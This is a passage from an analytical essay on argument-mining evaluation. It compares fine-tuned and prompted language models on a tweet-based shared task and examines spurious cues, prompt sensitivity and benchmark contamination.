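| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.788 | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.650 | 0.510 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.673 | 0.603 |
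| Routing, hybrid | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-2-27B, prompted | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.665 | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.785 | 0.841 |

With the essay rules held constant, Mistral's score fell by 0.17 and RoBERTa's by 0.09 when they moved from essays to tweets. With the debate rules held constant, their scores fell by 0.11 and 0.09 from debates to tweets. A different definition can't explain these drops. The tweets can't be especially hard to label either, since the prompted models scored well above 0.7 on the same items.

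Switching the same tweets from the essay or debate rules to TACO's own, which were not in the training data, lowered Mistral's macro F1 by another 0.11 to 0.14 and RoBERTa's by another 0.07. So for these two systems, new text and a new definition each account for roughly half of the total drop. This is better evidence than the earlier transfer matrix could give, and it shows that both competing explanations for the matrix's low scores are partly right. The split is approximate, because the share of arguments may vary among the three sets of labels and macro F1 is sensitive to that share.

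The drops in performance on new text are consistent with reliance on surface cues, but tweets differ from essays in style as well as topic, and the change in style could also have caused the drops. RoBERTa also received a domain identifier with each sentence, which may have led it to learn different rules for each dataset.

The prompted models scored lower on the known datasets partly because they lacked the labelling conventions. GPT-5.2 had its lowest score, 0.476, on FINARG, a dataset of company earnings calls. The organisers' sample entry for FINARG has a dash where the guidelines should be. The fine-tuned models, which could learn the conventions from FINARG's labels, scored about 0.67.

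GPT-5.2 scored 0.914 on AEC, where the labels seem to depend on five phrases. It would not score that high by judging whether the sentences are arguments, and models that Feger and colleagues trained on other datasets never exceeded 0.63 on AEC. GPT-5.2 presumably got the phrase rule from its prompt. A prompted model can evidently apply a surface rule very well once given one, so GPT-5.2's average on the known datasets partly reflects this ability.

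### What differs between the runs

The fine-tuned and prompted systems differ in much more than their training. GPT-5.2 is far larger than Mistral-7B and was pretrained differently, and its pipeline added context from the source text. Johannes Widera, who developed the pipeline, calls the method in-context learning in the title of his paper, listed in the programme of Touché (2026). The term usually means that the prompt contains labelled examples. The arginvariant team refined its prompts in response to errors. A prompted system may therefore still have been developed with benchmark labels. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a team would have to enter the same model twice, once fine-tuned and once prompted, with the same context and guidelines.

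The choice of model alone can greatly affect scores. The same team used Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, which are the same size, with refined prompts, but the models' average scores on the known datasets differ by 0.10. On the student essays, Gemma-2 scored 0.788, while Gemma-3 scored 0.470, which is worse than guessing.

The runs are not independent either. The three people who wrote the arginvariant paper also co-wrote The Wildcards' paper, and these two teams supplied six of the eight runs. The top five runs scored within 0.03 of each other, and a score of 0.8 on 340 sentences has a standard error of about 0.02. The extra labels do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they belong to the same 340 tweets. The gap of 0.20 between GPT-5.2 and Mistral is much too large to be noise.

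All the new sentences also came from a single source. A model that fails on tweets may do better on newspaper editorials, and Boglioni and colleagues found that success on one outside test set does little to predict success on another. An earlier comparison, *How to handle different types of out-of-distribution scenarios in computational argumentation*, found that learning from examples in the prompt works very well when the domain changes but is not better for every kind of shift. Moving from essays to tweets is a change of domain, so the shared task may have favoured the prompted systems.

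Some of GPT-5.2's advantage may have come from the context. *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026) tested a prompted model on parts of generated stories, with and without the surrounding narrative. Macro F1 was 0.508 with the narrative and 0.375 without it. The difference was greatest for premises, where F1 rose from 0.113 to 0.651. Whether a statement serves as a reason often depends on what it supports, so a model should use the context. But finding the right context is difficult. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), a prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.81 at identifying arguments, mostly from outside the datasets discussed here, but only 0.59 at extracting their exact context. The researchers had used the same annotations to develop the prompts, so both figures may be somewhat high.

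### Prompted models on older benchmarks

In *ArgBench*, Ajjour and colleagues prompted ten open-weight models from five families, as well as GPT-4.1, on 46 argumentation tasks. GPT-4.1 did best. Its average over the 16 argument-mining tasks was 0.536 with instructions alone and 0.597 with four examples. These averages are not comparable with the shared-task scores, because some *ArgBench* tasks have up to six labels and others require a model to mark the exact boundaries of each argument.

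The examples lowered the average argument-mining score of four of the 11 models. Ajjour and colleagues analyzed Mistral-22b's errors and found that it tended to choose positive labels, such as "better" when comparing two arguments. Asking models to reason step by step also had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-4.1's average on argument-reasoning tasks from 0.556 to 0.465. Across the models Ajjour and colleagues examined, errors often came from emotional language or failure to follow instructions.

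They also fine-tuned models on all but one of the tasks and tested them on the remaining one. On five such tasks, Mistral-22b averaged 0.569, compared with 0.639 when it was trained on the target task. GPT-4.1 also averaged 0.569, without fine-tuning. Mistral-22b's score fell sharply for judging whether two arguments are similar (from 0.636 to 0.468) but only slightly for detecting personal attacks (from 0.912 to 0.890). This experiment changes the task as well as the data, so it is better evidence of how skills transfer than of shortcuts within one task.

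One of the 46 tasks is the choice between two warrants that Niven and Kao studied. *ArgBench* lists the claim and the two warrants as the task's input, but not the reason that the warrant is supposed to connect to the claim. If the list is complete, this is a partial-input test. BERT reached 73% in its best run when given only the claim and warrants, so a good score would not be evidence that a model can complete an argument.

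*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, DeepSeek and GPT models on two public collections, UKP and Args.me. GPT-5.2 did best, with an accuracy of 78.0% on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. Always answering "no argument" on UKP would score 56%. Experts agreed on only 86% of the UKP labels, so GPT-5.2's accuracy was not very far below the rate of human agreement. Args.me, which comes from debate websites, contains only arguments for or against a position, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell an argument from a non-argument.

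Pietroń and colleagues asked each question with four differently worded prompts and combined the answers by voting. Such techniques typically raised accuracy and F1 by 2% to 8%. The models' sensitivity to prompt wording is a weakness, because the text and the definition stay the same. The models also had trouble with implicit criticism, complex arguments and the relation between an argument and a specific claim. A model may miss implicit criticism because it looks for openly critical words, or because it tries to follow the reasoning and fails. A test to distinguish these causes would have to change the words but keep the criticism.

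### Associations from pretraining

Outside argument mining, *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) looked for particular cues that mislead prompted models in medical notes. The models had to extract whether a patient used drugs, and they often wrongly reported drug use in notes that mentioned alcohol or smoking. Given only instructions, Llama-70B made this mistake in 66% of the relevant notes that mentioned alcohol and 61% of those that mentioned smoking. It had not been fine-tuned on these notes, so it must have learned the association earlier.

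Changing the prompt reduced the errors without any retraining:

| Prompt for Llama-70B | False reports of drug use, notes mentioning alcohol |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% |
| Warning not to assume drug use | 40.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% |

Llama-70B must have been able to find the right answer in many of the notes it had got wrong. But fewer false alarms don't always mean that a model is interpreting notes more accurately, since a model that has become less likely to report drug use at all will also produce fewer. Even with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-70B was wrong in a third of these notes.

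The equivalent in argument mining would be a prompted model that labels a plain description of gun laws an argument because people usually argue about guns. The model could learn that association without a benchmark, since most online text about gun control is probably argumentative. The shared task can't detect this because it doesn't include tweets edited to change the topic while keeping the label.

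*LEX-EC* (2026) applied a form of deletion test to prompted models that judge personality from a person's writing. It masked much of the vocabulary but left function words and structural features. Some links between the models' judgements and the reference labels survived, while others, notably for extraversion in students' introductions, weakened repeatedly across models and prompts. The models were not retrained, so the result concerns the words they actually use, although the unusual masked text may also have disrupted them.

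### Cues in the prompt

The examples in a prompt act as a tiny training set, so they contain many accidental cues. Suppose a prompt has two arguments and two non-arguments, and an irrelevant feature occurs in half of all sentences. The chance that the feature appears in both arguments and neither non-argument is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Among 1,000 such features, about 62 would be expected to fit the four labels perfectly. With eight examples, the chance falls to 1 in 256 and the expected number to about four. Adding examples therefore removes accidental cues quickly, but it doesn't remove a cue that the whole dataset shares.

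According to *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025), Tang and colleagues (2023) found that large language models pick up spurious correlations from the examples in a prompt, and Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that these models rely on word overlap, negation, position and style. Word overlap and negation had already misled BERT on natural language inference.

Newer models can still be misled by examples in the prompt, though not necessarily by a cue in the text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether a contract clause is a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. On a subset of 154 cases, it got 53.9% right with the examples and 92.9% without them. This shows that a score near chance can come from the format of the prompt even when the model can do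 the task well. A fixed preference for one answer is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because it doesn't depend on anything in the clause, but the low scores of some prompted systems on the known argument datasets may have similar causes.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that instructions unrelated to the task can substantially alter a model's performance on mathematics, narrative reasoning and general knowledge, and can make it favour the first option or choose wrong answers. The effects depended on the combination of model, benchmark and prompt, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of what a model can do.

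### Test data seen in pretraining

A large language model may also have seen the test items before. This is called contamination, and like a shortcut, it can raise a model's benchmark score even if the model lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished ones. Models that were more likely to generate the public benchmark's examples tended to show larger gaps.

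*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for benchmark items and found both the question and the answer for most of the contaminated ones. New benchmarks are hard to keep out of training data because people quickly copy them into other repositories, forums and datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains. Larger models also memorise more text word for word. Contamination is also hard to detect afterwards. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the statistical signs of memorised text can be weak in modern models and the developers of closed models don't disclose their training data.

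Argument datasets differ in how likely their labels are to appear in a model's pretraining data. UKP's sentences come from the web, but crowdworkers labeled them later, so the pretraining data could include a sentence many times without its label. Args.me's arguments come from debate websites that show which side each argument is on. Pretraining data that includes those pages may contain the arguments and their labels together, which could have contributed to GPT-5.2's 91.9% on Args.me. The Args.me task is also easier because it has two labels, while UKP has three.

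The shared task's organisers relabelled the tweets partly to guard against contamination. TACO had been public since 2024, so its original labels could have been in the pretraining data of recent models, but the essay-style and debate-style labels were new. All six prompted and routing runs scored higher on the original labels than on either new set, whereas both fine-tuned runs scored lower on the original labels. Memorised labels would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if TACO's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "argument" or if its labels are more consistent.

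The eight runs keep the same order when the original labels are left out and only the two new sets are scored, with GPT-5.2 still ahead of the fine-tuned Mistral by 0.773 to 0.636. Memorisation could still affect these scores, because a memorised TACO label is correct wherever the new definition agrees with the old one.
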